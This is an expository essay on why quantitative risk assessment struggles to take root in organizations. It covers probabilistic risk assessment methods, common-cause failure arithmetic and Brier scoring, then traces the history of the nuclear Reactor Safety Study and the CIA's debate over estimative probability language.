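# Why quantitative risk assessment keeps failing to take root in organizations

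## Risk as a number, and what it means for an organization to use it

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating in numbers how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Engineers do it for reactors and spacecraft, banks for trading losses, and intelligence agencies occasionally for wars. It is most useful, and hardest, for disasters too rare for anyone to learn their frequency by counting them. The engineering form, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), instead calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the smaller events that lead to it. American aerospace engineers developed the basic methods in the 1960s. Since then, organizations have adopted such estimates and dropped them, and some have adopted them again.

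### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard definition of risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each possible accident gives a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets.

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common shorthand "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death both equal 0.001 expected deaths, but few people would treat them alike. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, adopted their three questions (what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be). But NRC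 staff members Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) concede in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that some commission documents still use the product, because a single figure is easy to compare with a numerical goal.

No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of nuclear plants, said they worried more about accidents its analysts had not thought of than about those on its list. Kaplan and Garrick answered that analysts should add a category called "other" and estimate its probability too, using as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This at least makes the gap explicit, but a few years without a very rare event are weak evidence of its probability, so the figure for "other" depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Siu and colleagues report that, in practice, analysts typically leave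 this kind of uncertainty unquantified.

### Two pumps

PRA relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree works forward from an initial event, such as a burst cooling pipe, through the success or failure of each safeguard. A fault tree works back from the failure of one safeguard to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches of the event tree. Analysts then multiply along each sequence and, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, add up all the sequences that end in the same damage. For damage to the reactor core, the total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

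Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years and then needs at least one of two backup pumps. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. The fault tree for "no backup cooling" has both pump failures under an AND gate, so if the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 to get a one-in-a-million chance that both pumps fail when needed.

Real pumps are rarely independent. The same factory made them, the same crew services them, and one flood can drown both. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards at once. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta factor model, which an NRC handbook for risk analysts still recommends where data are scarce. It splits each pump's failure probability Q into a separate part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ, which takes out both pumps together. The fault tree gains an OR gate (either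 both pumps fail separately or the shared cause strikes), and the chance of losing both becomes roughly

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

If 5 percent of failures share a cause, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.0000009 + 0.00005, or about one in 20,000. This is some fifty times higher than it would be if failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. With a third identical pump, the probability that all of them fail would drop to one in a billion if failures were independent, but in this model it would stay at about one in 20,000.

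Multiplying by the one demand every ten years turns these chances into yearly frequencies:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both pumps fail, per demand | Both pumps fail when needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 2 percent | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| 4 percent | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 5 percent | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The 5 percent is an illustration, but it is roughly right. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2021) estimate the general share for a pair of components in American nuclear plants at about 2 percent, using data from 1997 to 2015. The estimate from 1991 to 2005 data was 4 percent. For one class of backup pump failing to start, they estimate 3.65 percent. The events have become rarer, falling from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

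### Where the numbers come from

Those shares come from failure records, the better of the two main sources. Plants test pumps often, and hundreds of similar pumps are in service, so analysts can count failures. When a plant is new, they can use experience from similar systems. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) recounts that the designers of the first nuclear power stations drew on the Navy's experience with submarine reactors. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, lets analysts start with an estimate based on similar plants and adjust it as their own plant's record grows.

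Some links in the chain have nothing to count, so analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating it as an easy substitute for the missing science. Experts can also be wrong in either direction. Siu and colleagues note that early reactor studies used expert guesses of how often accidents would start, and that later statistics showed lower rates. Those guesses erred on the safe side, but analysts should not count on that.

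Analysts can test the experts using a procedure known as the Classical Model. The experts also answer questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn, and the judgments of those who do well get more weight. A review described by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) checked the model in this way against 33 professional studies. The model also regularly informed decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during a volcanic eruption that began in 1995 and continued for more than two decades.

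Whatever its source, a risk estimate is a range. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know the frequency of core damage can still assign probabilities to its possible values. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the analyst is 90 percent sure that the frequency lies between one in a million and one in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the analyst's belief follows the bell-shaped curve (on a logarithmic scale) that engineers usually assume, the middle value is one in 100,000. The average is 2.7 times higher because unlikely but high frequencies raise it. The NRC compares the average with its guidelines, so an estimate can exceed a limit even when its middle value is below it.

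Published ranges are also usually too narrow, because they typically reflect uncertainty about inputs such as the pump failure rate but not about whether the model has the right structure.

### One design or two

Much of this doubt shrinks when the task is to compare options. Suppose the plant could buy its second pump from a different maker and so cut the shared causes from 5 percent of failures to 1 percent. Both pumps would then fail together once in about 91,000 demands, an improvement of 4.6 times. If the analyst was badly wrong and each pump really fails three times in 1,000 demands, both estimates get three to four times worse, to about one in 6,300 for the original pair and one in 26,000 for the mixed pair. The improvement is still about fourfold, and the mixed pair is still the better purchase. An error in how often the plant needs its pumps would cancel out of the ratio.

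Subtraction helps in another way. If an earthquake threatens both designs equally, a mistake about earthquakes cancels out when one risk is subtracted from the other. For this reason Siu and colleagues regard the change in core damage frequency as less sensitive to many uncertainties than the frequency itself. Neither method corrects an error in whatever differs between the designs, here the 1 percent.

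Kaplan and Garrick objected to "relative risk", which they thought had been introduced because people distrusted the separate estimates. They would have compared the full ranges for the two designs. Still, an engineer choosing between pumps can work with a ratio, while a regulator who sets a limit of one in so many years needs the absolute estimate, which is the weaker of the two.

### Keeping score

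A stated probability can be checked once the outcome is known. In 1950, Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau, proposed a way to do this. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines the usual modern version of the Brier score as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it rains and 0.8², or 0.64, if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent always gets 0.25.

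Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also counted the error on "no rain", which doubles every score. Ten real forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters had some skill at telling rainy occasions from dry ones.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes there is a 70 percent chance of rain can expect a modern score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying rain is certain.

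Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 80 percent of the days given an 80 percent chance of rain. In a series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that rain fell in only half of the cases where the forecasters had put its chance at 80 percent or more. The forecasters could see this error and correct it. But good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecast of "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

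"Rain is likely" can't be scored this way because it gives no number to subtract from the outcome. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 55 percent would score a dry day at 0.30, one who takes it to mean 90 percent would score it at 0.81, and the forecaster is free to pick a meaning afterward. Paté-Cornell also objects that words cannot handle dependence between failures. In the case of the pumps, "each pump is unlikely to fail" fits a joint failure once in a million demands as well as one in 20,000.

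Estimates of rare disasters are also hard to test against experience. One analyst might put a plant's yearly chance of core damage at one in 10,000, and another might put it at one in a million. Forty years without core damage would have a 99.6 percent chance under the first estimate and a 99.996 percent chance under the second, so that record couldn't show which was right, even though the estimates differ a hundredfold. People can check the smaller events that go into the estimate, such as pump failures and near misses, and have outsiders review the reasoning. The NRC staff base their confidence in PRA on checks of this kind.

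### Computed, consulted, binding

An organization can use a risk number to three degrees. At the lowest, an engineer calculates that both pumps fail once in 20,000 demands, and the report goes into a file. At the next, managers consult the number. When deciding whether to buy a pump of another make, they weigh it with the price and the engineers' other worries, and it could change their decision. At the highest, the number is binding. The plant's license might require it to shut down if the estimate is worse than one in 30,000, and to stay shut until its owner has fixed the problem, regardless of what the managers think.

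Under the imaginary license, the pair of pumps would fail the limit if 4 percent of failures share a cause and pass if 2 percent do. The older and newer American records gave those two shares, so an analyst's choice of which years to count would decide whether the plant runs. People can tolerate that much doubt in a number that is one consideration among several, but when the number is binding, they have good reason to dispute it and some reason to distort it. A limit can also be binding without relying on a probability. AI companies' capability thresholds, for example, are rules about risk, but they state what a model can do and don't use a risk number.

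Risk numbers have taken root in an organization when it produces them routinely, checks them against outcomes or by review, and can still change a decision because of them after their first sponsors have left. Calculating them, however often, is not enough. It is enough for decision makers to consult the numbers if they really take them into account, and the evidence for that is a decision that would have gone the other way without the number. The numbers don't have to be binding. The NRC's policy, for example, is that risk results are never the sole basis for a decision, and a number used under that policy can still take root. Making numbers binding also doesn't guarantee that they take root, since a rule can oblige people to produce a figure that nobody checks. Praise for the method is not evidence either way.

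Organizations with the most to lose from a rare disaster have often paid for such numbers and admired the technique, then set the results aside. After the Apollo fire of 1967, NASA's office for crewed flight began drafting numerical safety goals, but the agency did not adopt them. According to a history in the magazine *Resources*, the reason given at the time was that managers would not appreciate the uncertainty. Another reason emerged in the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986: the early estimates of catastrophic failure were high enough to threaten the space program politically. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) likewise attributes the agency's retreat from such calculations to results that showed an unacceptably low probability of success. The official reviewers of the 1975 reactor study found its uncertainties "greatly understated",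 but the NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* records that they also recommended that the commission use the method more widely. Both agencies did return to PRA after accidents, however, and by 2016 the NRC had risk models of every operating commercial reactor in the United States, so an explanation has to cover why organizations take the method up again as well as why they drop it.

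## Reactor accident probabilities, 1953 to 1979

The engineers who designed the first American power reactors listed the accidents they considered "credible", such as a loss of outside electric power or a major break in the cooling system, and designed each plant to survive them. They left out accidents they judged incredible, such as a meteor strike. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that they took probabilities into account only through engineering judgment, without figures. A regulator could use this method to check whether a plant could cope with every accident on the list, but not to determine how safe the plant was.

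### A chain of small failures

That question came up early at Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear energy until Congress abolished it, set up a committee of outside experts to review reactor safety. Under the physicist Edward Teller, the committee proposed to keep people away from reactors by a simple rule:

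distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

A 250-megawatt reactor would need five miles of empty land on every side. Some of the circles drawn by this rule extended beyond the large Hanford reservation. Closing the reactors was hardly an option because the country wanted the plutonium, and General Electric, which ran the site, could not provide the "foolproof" safety devices that the committee asked for. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that the committee suggested an alternative in 1950. Other industries already assessed their risks as probabilities, and the members would stop worrying if someone could show that the chance of a disaster at Hanford was only one in a million.

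In 1953 General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed a way to get such a figure in a memorandum called "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". He reasoned that a disaster would come at the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. There had been no disasters to count, but engineers could study each link separately and combine the results. The two-pump calculation uses the same reasoning, which nobody carried through for a whole power plant until some twenty years later.

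Eight months later General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and every path they missed would make the total too low. They had also recorded failures in a form that did not suit the statistical method, and the statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. Wellock adds that operating experience and computing power were scarce. The company kept collecting failure data on components, but in 1964 its staff still described the larger effort as unsuccessful.

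### Worst cases without odds

In the 1950s Congress was considering a bill under which the government would cover part of the damage from an accident at a civilian power reactor, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how large the damage could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out the effects of the worst accidents it could conceive of at a typical plant. The AEC published the results in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its number, WASH-740. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the estimate was as many as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

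The Brookhaven group also asked experts how likely such an accident was. Some refused to give a number because doing so would imply that anyone could know it. The AEC used the others' answers to put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but added that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". Readers therefore got a specific death toll but only a vague assurance that an accident was unlikely, and opponents of nuclear power quoted the death toll. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

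In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. The AEC's head of reactor research had warned that applying the same methods to the larger reactors then on order might give a worse result. The new estimate was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion. The AEC then tried to soften the result with probabilities and hired a California contractor, Planning Research Corporation. One estimate, based on the little operating data available, put major accidents at no more than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year with 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined failure data, plant diagrams and a good deal of judgment, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. For a single reactor, the higher probability means about one accident in 100 million years, and the lower means one in a period some 700,000 times the age of the universe.

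The two ends of the second estimate differ by a factor of a hundred million, and its optimistic end differs from the first estimate by a factor of twenty trillion. According to Bartel, the AEC attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, which nobody knew how to estimate. The regulatory staff judged the numbers useless, and the AEC never published the update, partly because of these flaws and partly because of how the public might react.

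### Numbers nobody could check

The AEC might have left the matter there if reactors had not grown larger. Until the mid-1960s it could say that even if a core melted, the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) would hold in the radioactivity. In 1966 its reviewers realized that the molten core of one of the new large reactors might break through. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that from then on the industry had to argue that a disaster was very improbable rather than impossible.

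In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed an early risk threshold for reactors, a curve that set the highest tolerable probability for each size of radioactive release. In the United States the argument was about whether a reactor's emergency shutdown system would work when needed. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated in 1969 that such systems failed about once in 1,000 demands. His estimate allowed for causes that could disable several parts at once, such as the manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. General Electric put the chance of an accident resulting from a shutdown failure below one in 400 trillion. Multiplying probabilities easily produces figures that small. If five safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and share no cause of failure, all five will fail together once in a quadrillion demands.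 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

The dispute pushed the AEC staff to write down an informal goal of limiting the probability of a major accident to one in a million, and of any single sequence of events leading to one to one in ten million. Finding out whether a plant met the goal would have taken generations of reactor operation.

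### Why the AEC asked for a number anyway

Better tools had appeared by then. Bell Labs had devised fault trees for the American missile program in 1962, and reactor engineers had begun to borrow them, though mostly to compare designs. Hanauer doubted that fault trees could capture every way a reactor might fail. The AEC changed its mind mainly for political reasons.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of atomic energy, asked to see the unpublished 1965 update. The AEC refused but promised him a new study, which it planned to give to a few staff members with about $200,000. They were busy with license applications and made no progress. Meanwhile the new Environmental Protection Agency was pressing the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews. The AEC's ground for doing so was that their probability was about one in 100 million, a figure based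 on little but judgment. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards, and members of Congress talked of breaking up the AEC. The Joint Committee, afraid of losing control over nuclear power, pushed for a study.

In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the AEC wanted as an outside leader. Rasmussen warned him of "a significant lack of precision in our final result". In its written instructions that August, the AEC also conceded that the results would "of necessity" be imprecise in some respects.

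The AEC's general manager hoped the study would supersede WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey remembered the embarrassment of 1965 and did not want any calculation of deaths until the probabilities were convincing. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said in January 1973. Ramey also had the team add a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, airplanes and elevators. He was following the example of Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles who had argued in 1969 that such comparisons would win the public over. Saul Levine, the AEC engineer who ran the project day to day, was more interested in how regulators could use the method.

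Ramey relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen presented a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects had a one-in-a-million chance. Wellock calls the estimate "more judgment than method", since the team had done little of its fault-tree work. The sponsors had approved the study because of an estimate they expected it to confirm, and they were already using the study. The AEC wrote in its environmental reviews that the study would address the worst accidents, and in September Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

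### From a broken pipe to a death toll

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) took three years, about 60 people and four million dollars. The NRC published the final report in 1975 because Congress had dissolved the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new agency.

Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants in detail, one of each main type of American reactor. For each plant, they listed the events that could start an accident: leaks of various sizes in the cooling system, and "transients", disturbances such as a loss of outside power that force the reactor to shut down. They then drew an event tree for each event, branching according to whether each emergency system worked or failed, which produced thousands of possible accident sequences. They used fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail, based on records of broken pumps, pipes and valves and on estimates of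 how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. They accounted separately for common causes, which could make several systems fail at once. Finally, they added up the frequencies of the sequences that ended in a melted core to get the core-melt frequency.

To find out whom a melted core would hurt, the team next estimated how much radioactivity would escape in each kind of accident and grouped the accidents by the size of the release. It combined these groups with weather records from reactor sites, census figures for the people living nearby and a model of how fast they would evacuate. A computer worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. Finally, the team extended the results from its two plants to the 100 it expected to be running by about 1980.

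The calculated chance of a core melt was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 plants together. The per-reactor figure was fifty times the one in a million that the AEC's commissioners had heard two years before.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Event | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Experts' opinions | Major accident | About 1 in 1 million |
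| 1965 | Limited operating data | Major accident | At most 1 in 500 |
| 1965 | Judgment, failure data and diagrams | Major accident | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 1973 | Rasmussen's rough estimate | Core melt with serious health effects | 1 in 1 million |
| 1974 | Draft of WASH-1400 | Core melt | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1975 | Final WASH-1400 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |

Both the size of the risk and its sources were unexpected. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipes, but the team found that small leaks, transients and human error contributed more to the risk. Small leaks happen more often than large ruptures, so they would lead to more core meltdowns even if the emergency systems coped equally well with both. Wellock writes that the results surprised Rasmussen himself.

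The team expected a typical core melt to kill nobody soon afterward and to cause less than $1 million of off-site damage. It put the chance of ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor per year, so only about one melt in 150 would be that bad. The worst case it reported was 3,300 early deaths, close to the toll Brookhaven had published in 1957, but now with odds of about one in a billion.

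### Meteors and poker hands

Few people read beyond the report's executive summary, which had grown out of Ramey's section on everyday risks. The summary said that other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. It also said that a reactor accident was as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. Ray had already told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

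These comparisons had two weaknesses. First, the car and airplane figures were counts of actual deaths, while the reactor figures came from a long calculation. Notes under the charts did give a range for the reactor probabilities, a factor of five either way. Second, the charts showed only deaths soon after the accident, a limit stated in a footnote. According to a table elsewhere in the summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per year would cause 170 cancers a year, in a population that would normally have 17,000 a year. If that rate held for thirty years, the total would be about 5,000. The team estimated that an accident at those odds would cause fewer than ten early deaths.

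The NRC announced the report with a press release, which is quoted in papers that a later chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The chairman in 1975 called the report "a soundly based and impressive work" and stressed its conclusion that the risk was very low. The press release repeated the figures of 10,000 times and one in 5 billion. The NRC's internal review, in the weeks around the announcement, was hasty. Darrel Eisenhut, who took part, described it to the commissioners at a meeting (transcript in NRC, 1978). A handful of staff members had spent two weeks on parts of the report that were already in proof, without the summary or the complete model of the health effects. They found the method "appropriate" and "correctly applied".

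### What the Lewis group found

Critics outside the agency attacked both the calculations and the way the study team had answered comments on its draft. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, held hearings and told the agency that many people thought the report made its conclusions look more certain than they were. He wanted independent experts to write a new summary. The NRC offered a technical review instead and appointed a seven-member group chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included Frank von Hippel, a critic of the study, and Herbert Kouts, who had been associated with it.

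Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, firmly supported the method. They wrote that event trees and fault trees were sound, and that the NRC should expand their use, and do so faster, wherever it had enough data or expertise. They also defended the use of expert judgment for single steps in a sequence. But they criticized how Rasmussen's team had applied the method, and illustrated their criticism with a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core.

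The team had wanted the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of

(1/10,000)³ = 10⁻¹².

If instead one failure in 100 had a cause that disabled all three, the probability would be

(1/100) × (1/10,000) = 10⁻⁶.

The team did not know which figure was right, so it multiplied the two and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 500 times higher, and no evidence favored one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues also thought the lower of the two original figures was absurd, because it rested on the assumption that the rods had no weakness in common. If 1 percent of rod failures have a shared cause, the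 beta factor model gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶ for the same rods.

The calculation may have mattered less to the final result than the quarrel over it suggests. Lewis and colleagues remarked that it had drawn so much criticism because it was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove it wrong, and not because the study's conclusions depended on it more than on anything else. They preferred a later estimate by NRC staff, who had started from one real case, a shutdown system found inoperable during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. One failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests, implied that the system would fail about six times in 100,000 demands, which was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

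Other faults biased the risk estimate, some upward and some downward. The team had applied the results from two plants to 98 others without widening the range of error, although many of those plants lacked a feature that cut one kind of core-melt risk tenfold at the boiling-water plant the team studied. It had also dismissed fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error as minor, though the reviewers were not convinced. But it had not allowed for operators improvising, as they had done successfully during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. One procedure for smoothing the results was "plain wrong" and made the risk look larger than it was.

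The group therefore could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure only that the error ranges were "greatly understated". The members considered a factor of five around one in 20,000, or a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000, too narrow, but they could not say how wide the range should be. On the television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed with him about this. Von Hippel went further than the others, doubting in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt lay well below the limit set by experience. That experience then amounted to about 300 reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors. Even at one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 74 percent chance of seeing none in that time.

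The reviewers were harsher about the summary and the peer review. They found that the summary described the report poorly, underplayed both the possible consequences and the uncertainty, and had "lent itself to misuse". They also found that the full report was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it, and that the study team had evaded some good criticisms. They had some sympathy for the team, because the sound comments had arrived among a great many worthless ones. Still, they thought that part of the NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality" and kept defending the control-rod calculation long after it should have stopped.

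They also complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little priority to small leaks, transients and human error, which the study had found to be important sources of risk. This complaint attracted less attention. In at least one case, though, the study had changed a decision. It had traced the largest single contribution to core-melt risk at one type of reactor to a valve problem, and by 1978 the plants with that problem had dealt with it.

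### The statement of January 18, 1979

The NRC's staff spent the autumn of 1978 trying to agree on a response. At the meeting on December 14, a staff member named Bunch told the commissioners that his colleagues could not even agree on what the Lewis group had said, since people tended to find their own opinions in its report. Most of the staff rejected the view that the study was "discredited". Their draft statement did not criticize the executive summary. Bunch explained that the study group had written the summary, and that any misuse was in how the agency later described it. Commissioner John Ahearne was unimpressed by this distinction, because some members of the study group had been on loan from the agency. Ahearne had also understood Lewis to mean that the numbers were too uncertain for any use, even for comparing one risk with another, but some of the staff disagreed.

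The commission settled these points in a policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress on January 18, 1979. It followed Ahearne on the summary and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of it. It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and accepted the group's advice that nobody should use the absolute risk figures "uncritically". It also said, more bluntly than the group had, that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident.

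The same statement contained an endorsement. The commission expected its staff to use the parts of the study for which the data were good enough, and it supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". Instructions issued with the statement gave the details:

- The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs or requirements, if it took the Lewis group's criticisms into account.
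- It could not make them the "principal basis" for any regulatory decision.
- It could rank possible accidents by importance where the cases were similar enough, but it could estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only with adequate data and either a quantified uncertainty or a deliberately cautious analysis.
- Anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty, and every copy of the study now had to go out with the Lewis report attached.

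The commissioners still wanted their staff to consult the numbers. They also ordered detailed procedures for doing so by the end of June, better peer review, and a check on how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study. They sided with the staff against Ahearne's reading of the Lewis report by allowing comparisons, the more reliable use of a risk model.

The public heard mainly about the retraction. The *Washington Post* reported that the NRC had called the study unreliable, and the *New York Times* that the agency had revoked its support. Many of the NRC's staff seem to have understood the news as a retraction too. In an NRC history titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen set up the project and later ran the agency's office of reactor regulation, recalls "a chilling effect on the staff". Levine, by then the NRC's director of research, set about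 filling the gaps the reviewers had found, with work on earthquakes, fires and human error, so the same history oversimplifies a little when it describes risk assessment as dead for two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island. But most of those studies began only after the accident, so nobody can tell how far they would have got without it.

### Faulty arithmetic and public reassurance

The technical case against the overall figure was strong enough on its own. The estimate's stated range of error was wrong, and seven experts could not determine by how much after a year's work, so it was no basis for judging whether reactors were safe. The commission also had a technical reason to single out the total and keep the better-supported parts, because the total combines the errors of every accident sequence.

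That explanation accounts less well for the form of the rejection. Udall had asked for a review because of how the NRC presented the results, and the commission first disowned the summary, which contained no analysis of its own. The reviewers had not shown that reactors were more dangerous than the study estimated. The claim that other accidents were 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people could have been wrong by a factor of 100 and still have favored nuclear power, at least for early deaths. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said decades later that the study's accident frequencies were "more or less right". He was only one participant, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the study. If the NRC had used the figures only to decide which valves and leaks to worry about, an error range that was too narrow would probably have led to a corrected report and no letters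 to three committees of Congress.

The technical faults and the study's use as reassurance also made each other worse. The AEC had wanted a figure to counter WASH-740, and the NRC publicly praised the result after reviewing an incomplete text for two weeks. Its staff then found it hard to admit even the error in the control-rod calculation. Understated margins of error also made the comparisons with meteors and car crashes look much firmer than they were. On this evidence, the technical faults explain why the NRC dropped the overall figure, while the figure's use as reassurance explains the public disavowal and probably most of the staff's reluctance to use the methods afterward. The review upheld the finding about small leaks and human error, which had never featured in the publicity, but the NRC had still done little about it.

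## Percentages in American intelligence, 1951 to 1983

While the AEC was trying to estimate the probability of a reactor accident, American intelligence officers were arguing over whether to state the odds of a war. They had less data than the engineers, who could count pump failures, because governments seldom attack each other and usually hide their preparations. Intelligence reports therefore relied on estimative language, words such as "likely" or "remote" in place of a stated probability.

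### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow three years earlier. It was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies for the most senior officials. The agencies concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

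Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, was then deputy head of the office that produced these estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA's internal journal, he recalled that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between.

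About twenty specialists had also worked on the draft, and a committee of representatives from the agencies had approved it. They had agreed on the wording but not on the probability it expressed. The office had already issued 28 other estimates, and Kent wondered how many of them contained the same false agreement.

No attack came. On the modern Brier score, where lower is better, the board member who thought the chance was 20 percent would have scored 0.04, Kent 0.42, and the member who thought it was 80 percent 0.64. Nobody could score the published estimate, because "serious possibility" is compatible with all three of their probabilities.

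### Kent's table

Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Max Foster, did not propose to print numbers in the estimates. They wanted each phrase to stand for an agreed range of odds. They first picked eleven phrases and tried to attach odds to each, but saw that the evidence could never justify such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They then started from the odds and settled on five ranges:

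| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for important matters on which they could not estimate odds from the evidence, and they forbade any adjective before it. Under these rules, the board could not have written "serious possibility" in 1951. The members with the lowest and highest estimates would have had to choose between "probably not" and "probable", and would have discovered their disagreement.

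CIA officers showed the chart in lectures at war colleges, and a few copies went up on office walls. Other people laughed at it. Kent called his own side "mathematicians" and his opponents "poets", which he meant as mild abuse. The poets thought that a writer on uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense. One of them accused Kent of trying to give language "a bogus precision". They liked phrases such as "may well", which let a writer hint at odds that nobody has the evidence to state. Their best argument was that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that a carefully chosen word would be lost on those readers. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

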